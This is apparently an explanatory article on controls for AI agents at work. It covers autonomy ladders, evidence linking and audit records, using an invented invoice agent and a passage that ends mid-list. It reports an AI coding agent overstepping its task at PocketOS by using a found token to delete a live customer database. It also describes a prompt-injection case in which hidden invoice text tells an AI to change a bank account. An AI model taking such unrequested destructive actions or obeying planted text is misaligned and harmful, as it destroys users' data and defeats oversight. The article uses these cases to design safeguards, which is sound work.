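# Operational controls for AI at work: autonomy ladders, evidence linking and audit records

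## How work shared between people and AI fails, and what a control must do

Operational controls for AI are the rules, checks and records a company uses to keep automated work within limits it has chosen. They matter most for AI agents, which are systems that can use tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or changing records. Unlike a chatbot that drafts a letter for a person to send, an agent can send the letter itself. An agent's request to use a tool is called a tool call, and it is the smallest action a company can allow, block or log.

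Researchers disagree on what separates an agent from a chatbot. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of commercial products, required an agent to make at least three tool calls on its own, work from a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, have write access to a computer, and handle vaguely specified tasks.

In an invented example, a manufacturer runs an agent that handles 10,000 supplier invoices a month. All figures for this company are illustrative. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order, writes to the supplier if the two disagree, changes the supplier's bank details on request, and releases the payment. Looking up a purchase order and overwriting an account number are similar tool calls in the software, but a mistake in the lookup wastes a few seconds, while a mistake in the account number can lose the whole payment.

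Three controls apply to a system in which people and an AI agent share work. An autonomy ladder is an ordered set of levels that define how far the agent may act without a person's approval. An evidence link is a stored connection from one claim or action to the exact passage and version of the source that supports it. An audit artifact is a record that lets someone outside the work check what people and the agent decided, did and approved.

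### From principle to control

An operational control is a rule built into daily work that prevents, detects or corrects a failure and leaves proof that it ran. The manufacturer's code of conduct might state the principle that people remain responsible for payments, and its finance manual might add a policy that staff must verify any change to a supplier's bank details before paying, but neither text can stop a payment. With an operational control, the payment system would hold any payment to a changed account until a named clerk had phoned the supplier on the number already on file and entered the result. The system would store that entry with the clerk's name and the time.

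Many companies stall before that last step. Keith Bloomfield-DeWeese of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, says firms with advanced AI programmes have stated principles such as human oversight but struggle to turn them into workflows and controls (ISACA, 2026). ISACA also quotes a post by Tamim Ahmed, which lists what a company needs in an incident beyond a policy: clear ownership, escalation paths, decision authority, fallback options and tested procedures.

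Accountants sort controls by when they act. The phone call before payment is preventive. A nightly comparison of all changed accounts with the suppliers' confirmations is detective, because it finds errors afterwards. A procedure for recalling a payment and restoring the old bank record is corrective. The 2025 revision of the US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* puts prevention first. That order suits payments, because money sent to a fraudster may be impossible to recover, even if someone notices quickly.

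In *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), COSO, which publishes a widely used internal control framework, describes two complications that generative AI adds. First, the output is probabilistic and can be wrong even when stated confidently, so a control should treat it as a claim that needs validation. Second, automation multiplies errors as well as output. A clerk who misreads a discount rule spoils a few invoices before a colleague notices, whereas an AI agent can apply the same misreading to thousands.

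### Six failures to control

- The agent acts beyond what anyone asked. A clerk tells it to clear a backlog of unmatched invoices, and it edits the purchase orders until they match.
- An action reaches further than expected. The agent corrects the bank account of one branch of a supplier, but twelve branches share that record, and the next payments to all twelve go to the same account. No one attacked the system, and the agent broke no instruction.
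- Planted text hijacks the agent. An invoice carries a line in white type on a white background, telling any AI system that reads it to replace the supplier's account number. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Staufer and colleagues found documented vulnerabilities of this kind in two of the five browser agents they studied.
- The agent makes a claim without a real source. It tells a supplier that the contract allows a 3% deduction for late delivery, and the contract has no such clause.
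- A person approves without reading, clicking through forty changes of bank details before lunch.
- Nobody can reconstruct a decision. In November an auditor asks why the company paid a March invoice at more than the agreed price. The log holds the amount and the time, but not the version of the purchase order that the agent read, nor the name of whoever approved the payment.

*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) gives a rather different list. It draws on research in healthcare, journalism, education, management and defence, and divides collaboration into four stages (task allocation, interaction, feedback and adoption). It names six clusters of risk: too much or too little trust in the system ("trust miscalibration"), mental overload, an accountability gap, capability erosion, AI objectives that diverge from human ones, and the anxiety and stress of working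 with AI.

The two lists only partly overlap. Approval without reading appears in the taxonomy as rubber-stamping, a form of trust miscalibration. The decision nobody can reconstruct is similar to the accountability gap, though Ahmed and colleagues are more concerned with who bears responsibility than with whether a record survives. Hijacking and unexpected reach have no separate cluster. The taxonomy mostly covers what happens to people's judgement, while a list made for designing controls has to include what happens to records and money.

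The taxonomy also includes capability erosion, the gradual loss of skill in people who hand their work over, which the invoice list leaves out. Blocking a single tool call can't prevent it. It weakens controls because a clerk who has not matched an invoice by hand for two years is probably a worse judge of the agent's matches. Ahmed and colleagues also argue that one risk can lead to others. Heavy checking work tires reviewers, who then take shortcuts and rely on the system. Detailed explanations meant to help reviewers can overload them and make them more likely to accept output uncritically. These pathways are theoretical, and the paper describes their strength and direction as largely untested. But they are a reason to be wary of fixing any one failure by giving reviewers more to read.

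### The PocketOS deletion

Two of the six failures, action beyond the request and unexpected reach, occurred together on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to run reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave a step-by-step account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

A coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system that engineers use for tests. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It looked for an API token, a password that lets one program command another, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to send a single deletion command to Railway, the company hosting PocketOS's data. The volume held the live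 customer database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but detecting the problem quickly made no difference. The next morning people came to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails.

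Railway's account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the sequence of events but differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access and says this token had the broadest because Railway's set-up flow did not make the right choice obvious. Crane also believed that deleting the volume had deleted the backups. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate off-site copies, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the data after Crane's post. In both accounts, the same protections were missing or inaccessible when the agent sent its command.

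| Step | Control that was absent | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent turns from a credential error to a deletion | A technical limit confining the task to staging | Preventive |
| It finds a token in an unrelated file | Storage of credentials where the agent cannot read them | Preventive |
| The token works for deletions | A token restricted to web domains | Preventive |
| Railway's system accepts the command at once | A confirmation that the agent cannot supply itself | Preventive |
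| The live data disappear | Delayed deletion, which Railway's dashboard had and its API lacked | Corrective |
| Crane has no answer on recovery after 30 hours | Backups the customer can see and reach, with a known recovery time | Corrective |

PocketOS's project settings and Cursor's built-in instructions both included written rules against destructive commands. Crane describes such instructions as "advisory, not enforcing", which seems right because they change what the model is likely to do, but nothing outside the model checks the result. Railway has since added an enforced control that delays deletions through the API by 48 hours. This makes a deletion a reversible action, meaning that people can fully undo its effects within a known time and at a known cost.

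Crane gives much weight to the agent's later explanation, which listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain itself will generate a plausible account whether or not it matches the process that produced the command. The logged command and the token's permissions are much stronger evidence.

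Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live database of a course platform while using the coding agent Claude Code. A set-up mistake on a new laptop had made it hard to tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. In an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev traces the trouble to an earlier decision to save money by letting a new project share the old one's network. In October, Landymore (2026) reported the loss of the final cut of a Swedish reality series in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*.

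### Whether such controls are missing

Incidents prove that gaps exist, but not how common they are. The AI Agent Index provides the broadest evidence on the products themselves. Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidates and documented 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025, filling in 45 fields of information for each. They used public material such as documentation, websites and demos, and did not test the agents' behaviour. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

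The Index rates autonomy from L1, where the user directs and decides, to L5, where the agent runs and the user watches. Chat assistants are mostly rated L1 to L3, and browser agents L4 or L5. On enterprise platforms, where a manufacturer might well build an invoice agent, people are closely involved while they design the agent, at L1 or L2. The finished agent often runs at L3 to L5, triggered by a new email or a changed record, with nobody taking part.

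The agents ask for approval only in some cases. Three command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, while four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it.

Ten products show a detailed trace of the agent's actions, and six show a summary of its reasoning. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only notify the user when they reach a limit. For many enterprise products, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether a customer can follow a single run, as the auditor asking about the March invoice would need to do.

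Twenty products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four others (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) run autonomously with no documented stop option. On some enterprise platforms, the customer can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so stopping one bad payment run would also stop the company's other agents.

The Index gives only partial evidence of missing controls. It marks a field "None" where the researchers confirmed that a feature does not exist, and "None found" where they found no public information. The 135 of 240 safety fields without public information therefore show a lack of disclosure, not necessarily a lack of controls. For example, a product with no documented stop option may have a stop button that only paying customers see. The Index also covers only what providers, the firms that develop or market AI systems,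 have published. It does not cover controls added by deployers, the firms that use those systems. A manufacturer using an agent with no built-in checks can add its own.

Evidence on deployers comes from surveys, which have a different weakness. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 people working in IT audit, governance, security and privacy. Of these, 36% said that humans approve most AI actions beforehand, 26% that humans review selected decisions afterwards, and 11% that humans step in only after an alert, while 20% did not know. More than half (56%) did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident. The full results, ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), show that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting AI down or overriding it. Only 12% reported a documented and regularly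 tested process.

Those answers measure what respondents know. A privacy officer may not know how long it takes to halt an AI system, while an engineer in the same organization does. The engineer's knowledge is less help, though, if the privacy officer is the one on call when the system has to be halted.

Other surveys need similar care. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. More than half said that their AI can act within defined rules without routine review, or complete whole processes with no human approval. An autonomy ladder is meant to allow action within defined rules, provided something enforces them, so such action is not in itself a lack of control. A more worrying finding is that 25% of firms that had deployed or scaled AI at speed reported a loss of visibility,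 control or agent permissions. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, relays figures from the accounting firm EY's survey of 202 senior decision-makers at large US public companies. In that survey, 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% admitted that they could not detect unauthorised agents in their systems.

The claim that controls are missing is therefore too strong. Nearly all the large companies that EY surveyed have formal policies, though ISACA found a comprehensive one in only 38% of organisations. Regularly tested procedures seem rare, at least for shutdown. For much of the rest, the people who should know whether a control exists do not know. An auditor would treat that ignorance as a deficiency in itself, because nobody can rely on a control without proof that it ran.

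### How the three controls depend on one another

Suppose the manufacturer made clerks approve every payment. At two minutes each, 10,000 payments a month would take about 333 hours, the work of two full-time employees (illustrative figures), and the clerks would probably stop reading them well before the end of the month. The autonomy ladder sets which actions need review. It might let the agent match invoices and pay known accounts without approval, but send every change of bank details to an approval gate, which holds an action until a person or an automated check allows it. If there were 150 such changes a month (also illustrative), a clerk could spend ten minutes on each and finish in 25 hours.

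Ten minutes are of little use if the clerk has nothing to check. If the gate shows only the agent's summary, "supplier confirmed new account", the clerk can judge little more than whether it sounds plausible. An evidence link opens the document at the passage where the new account number appears. The supplier record is shown beside it as a reviewed source, meaning that a named colleague has checked and accepted it. If the number came from a line of white text in an invoice, the clerk has a chance of noticing.

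The manufacturer still needs to know whether the clerk looked. A useful record holds the documents the clerk opened, the time the request stayed on screen, and the decision. A manager can use a month of these records to tell whether the clerk checked requests carefully or just clicked through them, and decide whether the agent should do more or less alone. Without them, the autonomy ladder is only a policy again, because the company has stated which changes need review but cannot show that anyone reviewed them.

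## What each level of an autonomy ladder permits

The first widely used autonomy ladder came from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how a person and a computer could share control of a remote vehicle's sensors and mechanical arms. In the wording that later researchers usually cite, their scale has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 it acts without asking. At level 7 it always reports what it did, at level 8 it reports only on request, at level 9 it reports only when its program calls for it, and at level 10 it ignores the person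 altogether.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal for an invoice agent. If the responsible clerk leaves early on a Friday, a change of bank details waits until Monday at level 5 but goes through at level 6.

A single number also doesn't show which part of a job the computer does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others. When a supplier asks to change its bank details, the invoice agent might collect and compare the documents without help, leave the decision to a clerk, and then enter the new account number itself.

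Some experimental evidence supports treating the functions separately. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a control task with 30 participants in which automating execution helped most while everything worked, but made recovery worse when the automation failed.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Their ladder runs from L1 to L5, like the ratings in the AI Agent Index, and names the user's remaining role. To show that the level is a design choice, they keep the agent's model, tools and request the same at every level. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

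- At L1 the user is an operator. The user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report or completes some code. It takes no action that the user has not requested or approved.
- At L2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the tasks, so that the agent might read reports while the user analyses data. The user can take over the agent's work at any time.
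- At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, asking for preferences and expert knowledge along the way. The user can pause it and send comments, but may have no way to take over or to edit the output directly.
- At L4 the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan only for information. It contacts the user when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off.
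- At L5 the user is an observer. The agent finishes the report alone. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, with nothing in between.

The user can lose the ability to take over at L3, loses a say in the plan at L4, and can only shut the system down at L5. An auditor can check a real product against these levels fairly easily by looking for specific controls, such as a takeover button.

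Feng and colleagues are less helpful on who should hold these controls. They define the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so in a system of several agents the "approver" may be another agent. Read literally, the definition also makes a supplier the user if its email sets the invoice agent to work, and the supplier could then approve its own change of bank details. A company that borrows these levels has to replace "user" with a named job.

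### Permission and capability

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a framework built for ExxonMobil, where they work. Its two scales are the permitted level, which is the autonomy an organisation authorises, and the capability level, which is what the system can technically do. Each permitted level requires at least the capability level in the same row of the table below, so a system at C3 may receive A1, A2 or A3, but not A4.

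| Permitted level | What people do | What the agent may do | Capability it requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1, "hands on" | Do the work, calling the agent for single tasks | Run one bounded task when called | C1: perception or simple reasoning, as in a pattern-recognition model |
| A2, "instructions on" | Give instructions, decide and act | Analyse, recommend and propose steps | C2: higher-level reasoning that can support a decision |
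| A3, "eyes on" | Supervise | Carry out a workflow whose actions have approval, are reversible or come with a way to limit the damage | C3: planning and tool calls for a task that a person has defined |
| A4, "mind on" | Set goals and constraints, and handle exceptions | Pursue the goal without approval of each step, even where a step is irreversible | C4: multi-step planning from a goal alone |
| A5, "mind off" | Set policy | Make and carry out decisions within that policy | C5: monitoring and adaptation, enough to run a whole operation |

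Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to operate at A1 to A3. A3 includes both agents that wait for approval and agents that act without it. Their example of a reversible action is a coding agent's change to a repository that keeps every earlier version, and their counterexample is an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. By the same reasoning, an invoice agent at A3 could correct a mismatched purchase order without approval but would need approval for a payment that the bank cannot recall.

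The two lowest levels are in a slightly odd order, because an A1 agent executes a small task while an A2 agent only advises. The agent's influence on a person's judgement increases from A1 to A2.

Capability sets only an upper limit on permission, as it does for human employees. An accountant who is able to approve a million-dollar payment may still need a second signature, because the rule reflects the cost of a mistake, who answers for it and whether anyone can undo it. A better model doesn't change those factors. If a vendor upgrades the model inside the invoice agent, the agent's capability level may rise immediately, but the bank is no more able to recall a payment than it was before.

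The rule that low capability should always mean low permission is more debatable. Feng and colleagues argue that a less capable agent can run by itself on simple, well-defined tasks, and describe one that has only a calculator and runs calculations in the background without supervision. Companies have let simple payment software run standing orders unattended for decades. On ExxonMobil's scale, such a program would be C1 and could never go beyond A1. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a tight scope, but their fixed pairing of levels does not allow this. The cap makes most sense for open-ended work, in which the agent has to choose its own steps.

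Autonomy and capability are also hard to keep separate. Feng and colleagues argue that they are distinct, yet propose to measure autonomy by running an agent on benchmark tasks without help, then adding user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a pass mark. The help it needed determines its level, and an agent that passes alone counts as L5. This test measures what the agent can do, so a company should read the result as a capability level, not a permission.

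When several agents work together, the rating has to cover the whole system. In one of ExxonMobil's systems, each component agent reached only C3. Together they could take a request to find and fix gaps in data, locate a gap, diagnose its cause and start a repair job, which is C4 behaviour. The same thing could happen if the manufacturer split its invoice agent into one agent that reads emails but cannot write to any record, and another that updates supplier records but accepts requests only from inside the company. Each looks harmless alone, but if the two are connected, a stranger's email can change the bank account in a supplier's record.

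deVadoss (2026), in *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents*, warns that small tests of each agent miss such behaviour, and that one agent's confident mistake becomes another's input. In an evaluation on 10,000 enterprise tasks, a swarm of small agents achieved "safe success" on 23.1%, compared with 45.2% for a single agent and 70.6% for the architecture that deVadoss proposes. These figures need some caution, since the same author designed the comparison and the winning entry.

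### A level written as a contract

Payment software can block a tool call only if it has a list of permitted tools and conditions it can check, so it cannot enforce a phrase such as "eyes on".

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy levels for agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It defines each level *k* as a five-part contract, Cₖ = (Tₖ, Rₖ, Gₖ, Uₖ, Bₖ).

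- T is the set of tools the agent may use, divided into tools that read, tools that propose a change and tools that execute one.
- R is the evidence the agent must collect before it reaches a conclusion or acts.
- G is the set of gates that no action can bypass.
- U covers rollout and audit: how the system introduces a change in stages, how it reverses the change and what it records.
- B sets budgets for such things as tool use, time and risk, together with the criteria for success.

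The ladder has four levels. A "copilot" only searches, retrieves and summarises. An "analyst" also runs diagnostic tools, but changes nothing without supervision. A "planner–executor" drafts changes and applies them through a short list of approved tools. A "closed-loop" controller acts continuously within a narrow range, with automatic rollback. The decisive step is from analyst to planner–executor, where the system first gets execute tools, and verification, rollback and audit become binding conditions.

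An auditor can test whether an agent kept its contract by reading the ordered log of its tool calls and their results. The log must contain all the required evidence and show that the agent stayed within its budgets, that every executed action passed its gate, and that the rollout and audit rules were followed. An agent can break its contract without doing any harm, for instance by entering a correct account number before anyone has phoned the supplier. It can also do harm while keeping its contract, because a gate checks only the conditions that somebody wrote into it. Bilal and colleagues note that a gate gives no guarantee against stale evidence, a faulty checker or circumstances outside its model.

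The example contract below is for the invoice agent at the planner–executor level. It covers only changes to a supplier's bank details, and all its limits are illustrative.

| Part | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Tools: read | The supplier's request, the supplier record, past payments and the contract |
| Tools: propose | A draft change to one supplier record |
| Tools: execute | Writing the approved draft to that record, or restoring the old details. The agent cannot release payments or edit the supplier's phone number |
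| Required evidence | A link to the passage containing the new account number, the current record as a reviewed source, and a list of all branches that share the record |
| Gates | The bank confirms that the account name matches the supplier. A named clerk phones the supplier on the number already on file and enters the result through a login the agent cannot use |
| Rollout and rollback | The system holds the first payment to the new account for 48 hours and keeps the old details for 12 months |
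| Audit | The system stores the request, the documents the clerk opened, the result of the call, the decision, the clerk's name and the time |
| Budgets | 20 tool calls per request and 15 changes a day |
| Stop rules | The agent stops and alerts a clerk if evidence is missing, a gate fails, a budget runs out, or two supplier records both fit the request |
| Success criteria | No change without a completed call, and old details restored within an hour of a reported error |

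The list of branches would have exposed the record that twelve branches shared. The ban on editing phone numbers prevents a less obvious kind of fraud. If the agent could update contact details, a fraudster might send in a new phone number and later a new bank account, and the clerk would call the fraudster to confirm the account. The last stop rule, adapted from a test by Bilal and colleagues, requires the agent to ask instead of choosing when two changes would both pass every check but have different effects.

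deVadoss proposes a different document, an "Agent Capability Contract" with 14 fields. It includes matters that the network contract leaves out, such as the accountable owner, what the agent must not do, what it may keep in memory, and when the company should retire it. It describes an agent, and the autonomy level is just one field. The manufacturer could sensibly use both, with one agent contract that names the head of accounts payable as owner and a separate level contract for each kind of action.

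So far such contracts are mostly proposals, and the case for the upper levels of the ladder rests more on engineering argument than on results. Bilal and colleagues call theirs a design and reporting template. Of the 185 records in their evidence base, only 13 evaluated language-model agents at work in operations. One of those systems was a copilot, seven were analysts and five could propose or make limited changes. None of the evaluations covered the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback, and no system showed independently assured closed-loop control.

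### Where equal numbers mean different things

A company that buys agents from several vendors may encounter several autonomy ladders at once. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, presents them as an invitation to discussion. IT-Online describes four levels that the research firm Gartner published in May 2026. deVadoss's ladder has five levels, starting at zero.

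| Level | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Reavis | Gartner | deVadoss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | Informs; people act | – | Retrieves and explains |
| 1 | Helps while the user runs the work | Runs a single task when called | Acts after approval of each action | Reads and summarises | Drafts; people act |
| 2 | Shares planning and work with the user | Advises only | Acts after approval of a plan or batch | Advises only | Prepares actions; people approve submission |
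| 3 | Does most of the work and consults the user | Acts under supervision | Decides alone within set boundaries | Acts after approval of each action | Executes reversible or low-risk actions under policy |
| 4 | Asks only when stuck or for sign-off | Pursues goals without approval of steps | Acts across a broad scope while people watch for anomalies | Acts alone within guardrails | Executes high-impact workflows after explicit risk acceptance |
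| 5 | Leaves the user only logs and an off-switch | Acts under delegated authority | Sets its own goals | – | – |

The ladders differ most clearly at Level 3. A Level 3 agent on Gartner's ladder needs a person's approval for every action, while one on Reavis's ladder might approve expenses of up to $1,000 without asking anyone. A finance director who read "Level 3" in a vendor's brochure and assumed Gartner's definition could release an agent that spends money unsupervised. Level 2 can be misread in the same way, since an A2 agent at ExxonMobil cannot execute anything, while a Level 2 agent on Reavis's ladder may make dozens of changes after one approval.

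An agent that needs approval for every action is at Level 1 on Reavis's ladder, roughly Level 2 on deVadoss's and Level 3 on Gartner's, and it falls within A3 at ExxonMobil. Feng's L4 has "approver" in its name, but the agent seeks approval only for consequential steps. No table can convert levels between these ladders, because Feng and colleagues sort by the user's role, Reavis mainly by how much a single approval covers, and deVadoss partly by the risk of the action. Asking a vendor which tools the agent can use without approval is safer than asking for the agent's level.

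### Objections to ladders

A single autonomy level for a whole product is too coarse for an agent like the manufacturer's, because routine matches need different treatment from changes to bank details. According to IT-Online, Gartner similarly argues that uniform rules either slow down simple agents, leading staff to build unapproved ones, or leave more autonomous agents with too little control.

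The usual answer is to set a level for each kind of action. Reavis raises this idea as an open question and worries that it could make a framework unwieldy. The contract form keeps it manageable, because an action that changes nothing needs only a short contract. The more serious difficulty is that actions combine. Editing a phone number seems trivial by itself, but it can defeat the check on bank details. Whoever sets levels per action also has to consider sequences of actions, for the same reason that a group of agents needs a rating as a whole. A single level for the product is still somewhat useful as a summary if it gives the highest level of any of the agent's actions.

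Numbering the levels also implies that the top one is the goal, which the people who build these ladders mostly reject. Feng and colleagues think the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, and see a place for it mainly where users would introduce errors or where the agent works in a closed environment. Reavis considers full autonomy unsuitable for companies today. At ExxonMobil, Zheng and colleagues call the gap between what a system can do and what it is permitted to do "a deliberate governance choice". Even so, they write of agents that "advance" to the next level as confidence grows, and a manager who reads that will probably treat a move up as progress. Names such as "analyst" and "planner–executor" encourage this reading less than numbers do.

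A company should also not assume that a middle level of the ladder, where people and the system share the work, is a cautious compromise between manual work and automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that people and the system performed worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone, though it tested only one control task and a modern agent may be a better partner. More automation also does not have to reduce human control. An agent that gathers every document on a bank-details request leaves the clerk better placed to refuse it, as long as the decision stays with the clerk.

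Finally, an agent can do harm even at the bottom of the ladder, where it takes no action. Suppose the invoice agent may only advise, and it labels an inflated invoice "matches contract, safe to pay". If a busy clerk then pays it, the system log shows a human decision, although the agent in effect made it. ExxonMobil recognises in its framework that advice "can indirectly degrade human decisions", and Gartner warns that it can anchor a person's judgement. Zheng and colleagues answer that a reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation before anyone acts on it, but this requires something to check the recommendation against. They chose the advisory level for one of their own systems partly because nobody could verify its outputs against an outside record, so protection there depends on the engineers' own judgement.

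An AI that only gives advice therefore needs a contract as well. Bilal and colleagues require a read-only copilot to link its observations to their origin, quote the source passages and, where available, indicate how recent the information is. Gartner adds accuracy tests and training in how far to rely on the output. Under these requirements, the invoice agent would have to show the price clause beside the invoice line, not just write "matches contract".

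## Deciding which actions need approval

Before setting a permitted level for each kind of action, a company has to judge how much harm the action could do and how likely it is to go wrong. Most cases depend on six factors: how large the loss could be, whether the action can be reversed, how many people it affects, how sensitive the data is, whether anyone can check the result, and whether the action has legal effect.

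### Six risk factors

An estimate of the loss from an error should include everything that would be lost before somebody noticed it. This total is easy to underestimate. A wrong payment of €400 costs at most €400, but a wrong bank account number for a supplier costs every payment sent to it until the supplier complains.

Reversibility depends on the outside world as well as on the software. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of a change that creates obligations, such as a contract or a sale. The agent can edit its own record back, but the other party still has the agreement. *POLAR* (2026) describes a gate based only on reversibility. Its developers hand-wrote a list of how each tool's changes can be reversed, and the gate blocks any call that the list gives no acceptable way to reverse.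 With the gate, four of six agents tested on airline tasks scored better on average. The list can still be wrong, though. If it classes a payment as reversible because the bank has a recall form, the gate will let the payment through even if recalls usually fail.

Two uses of the same tool can affect different numbers of people. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns each tool call, including its arguments, to one of four risk tiers, because the same command may delete a filtered selection of records or all of them. For the invoice agent, correcting the account of a supplier with one branch is a smaller action than correcting a record that twelve branches share.

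An action that changes nothing can still be risky if it involves sensitive data. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) puts tools that only search or read in the lowest of its three tiers. That works for reading purchase orders, but an agent that reads every supplier's bank details could later copy them into an email. IMDA treats access to personal or confidential data as a separate factor and says the risk grows if the agent keeps such data in memory between sessions.

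How easily a result can be checked against known facts also limits what a reviewer can catch. A clerk can compare an invoice total with the purchase order and the delivery note, but has no comparable record for checking the agent's opinion that a supplier had a good excuse for delivering late.

An action has legal effect if it changes someone's rights or duties, for example by accepting a higher price or admitting a breach of contract. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats legal effect as a fixed constraint. In its model, AI has no autonomy over a decision with legal effect on a person, however much money autonomy would save.

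An action should need approval if it scores badly on any one factor, even if its average risk score is low. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that under any weighted average, one system can beat another overall while doing worse on a critical dimension. Averaging scores for actions has the same problem. Emailing one supplier's prices to a competitor costs nothing that day, affects one company and creates no contract, so its average would be low, but nobody can undo the disclosure.

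*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* recommends the higher tier for borderline cases, on the grounds that a tier set too high only adds an authorisation step. That seems a little optimistic, because every unnecessary step takes up some of a reviewer's attention.

### How ExxonMobil chose two levels

The procedure that Zheng and colleagues describe at ExxonMobil starts from the highest autonomy level that the system's capability level allows. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering the potential impact, reversibility, accountability and any means of limiting damage. If it is not, they consider a lower level, down to A1, where people do the work and call the agent for single tasks. A system that is too risky even at A1 goes back for redesign.

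ExxonMobil assesses risk using questionnaires it already used for other AI systems. Zheng and colleagues tell other companies to use their own risk assessments or create them, so two companies could follow the same steps and choose different levels.

ExxonMobil's system for repairing drilling sensor data uses component agents that together reach C4. The company holds the system at A3 instead of A4. The main danger is the backfill job, which fills in missing data. Without oversight, it can corrupt other systems that use the data, introduce unnoticed errors, or waste a lot of computing power. A supervisor therefore monitors the results and approves consequential actions.

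The company was willing to let this system act because engineers can compare its output with the true data, each component agent reasons in only three or four steps, and the repairs are reversible. Zheng and colleagues say that A2, where the agent only recommends repairs, would also have been workable.

The description of the repairs as reversible is hard to reconcile with the warning about silent corruption. Engineers can undo a backfill job, but not the decisions colleagues made from the bad data before anyone noticed. Reversibility depends on how quickly someone detects the mistake, so a company that relies on reversibility also needs a detective control.

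The other system advises engineers in oil and gas fields, who have to review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. It searches job logs, inspection records and equipment drawings, and recommends findings. It is capable of C3, which would allow A3, but ExxonMobil holds it at A2. Besides the lack of an outside record to verify its outputs, Zheng and colleagues give three reasons:

- Physical actions are largely irreversible. Nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.
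- Correct interpretation often depends on experience that engineers have never written down.
- A wrong conclusion could endanger people as well as expensive equipment.

Software checks constrain the adviser's reasoning, and engineers make every consequential decision. Individual tasks that are narrow and reversible may move to A3 later if the checks on them improve.

Checkability and reversibility explain most of the difference between the two decisions. Both systems are one level below their maximum, but Zheng and colleagues say this is not a rule and that the maximum can be appropriate where a company understands and manages the risks. They leave evaluation of the framework to future work, so the cases are evidence of how ExxonMobil reasoned but not of whether it chose the right levels.

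### Singapore's limits and checkpoints

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework advises companies to limit what an agent can do before deciding which actions a person should approve. An agent should have only the tools and data its task requires, and should follow a set procedure where one exists. It should run where a fault can't spread far, and there should be a way to take it offline. IMDA prefers enforcing limits in software to writing them in a prompt. It says people should not give an agent more authority than they have, so a clerk who may approve payments up to €5,000 could not authorise the invoice agent to pay €20,000.

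The framework then suggests four kinds of approval checkpoint:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or doing something that may create liability.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
- Unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
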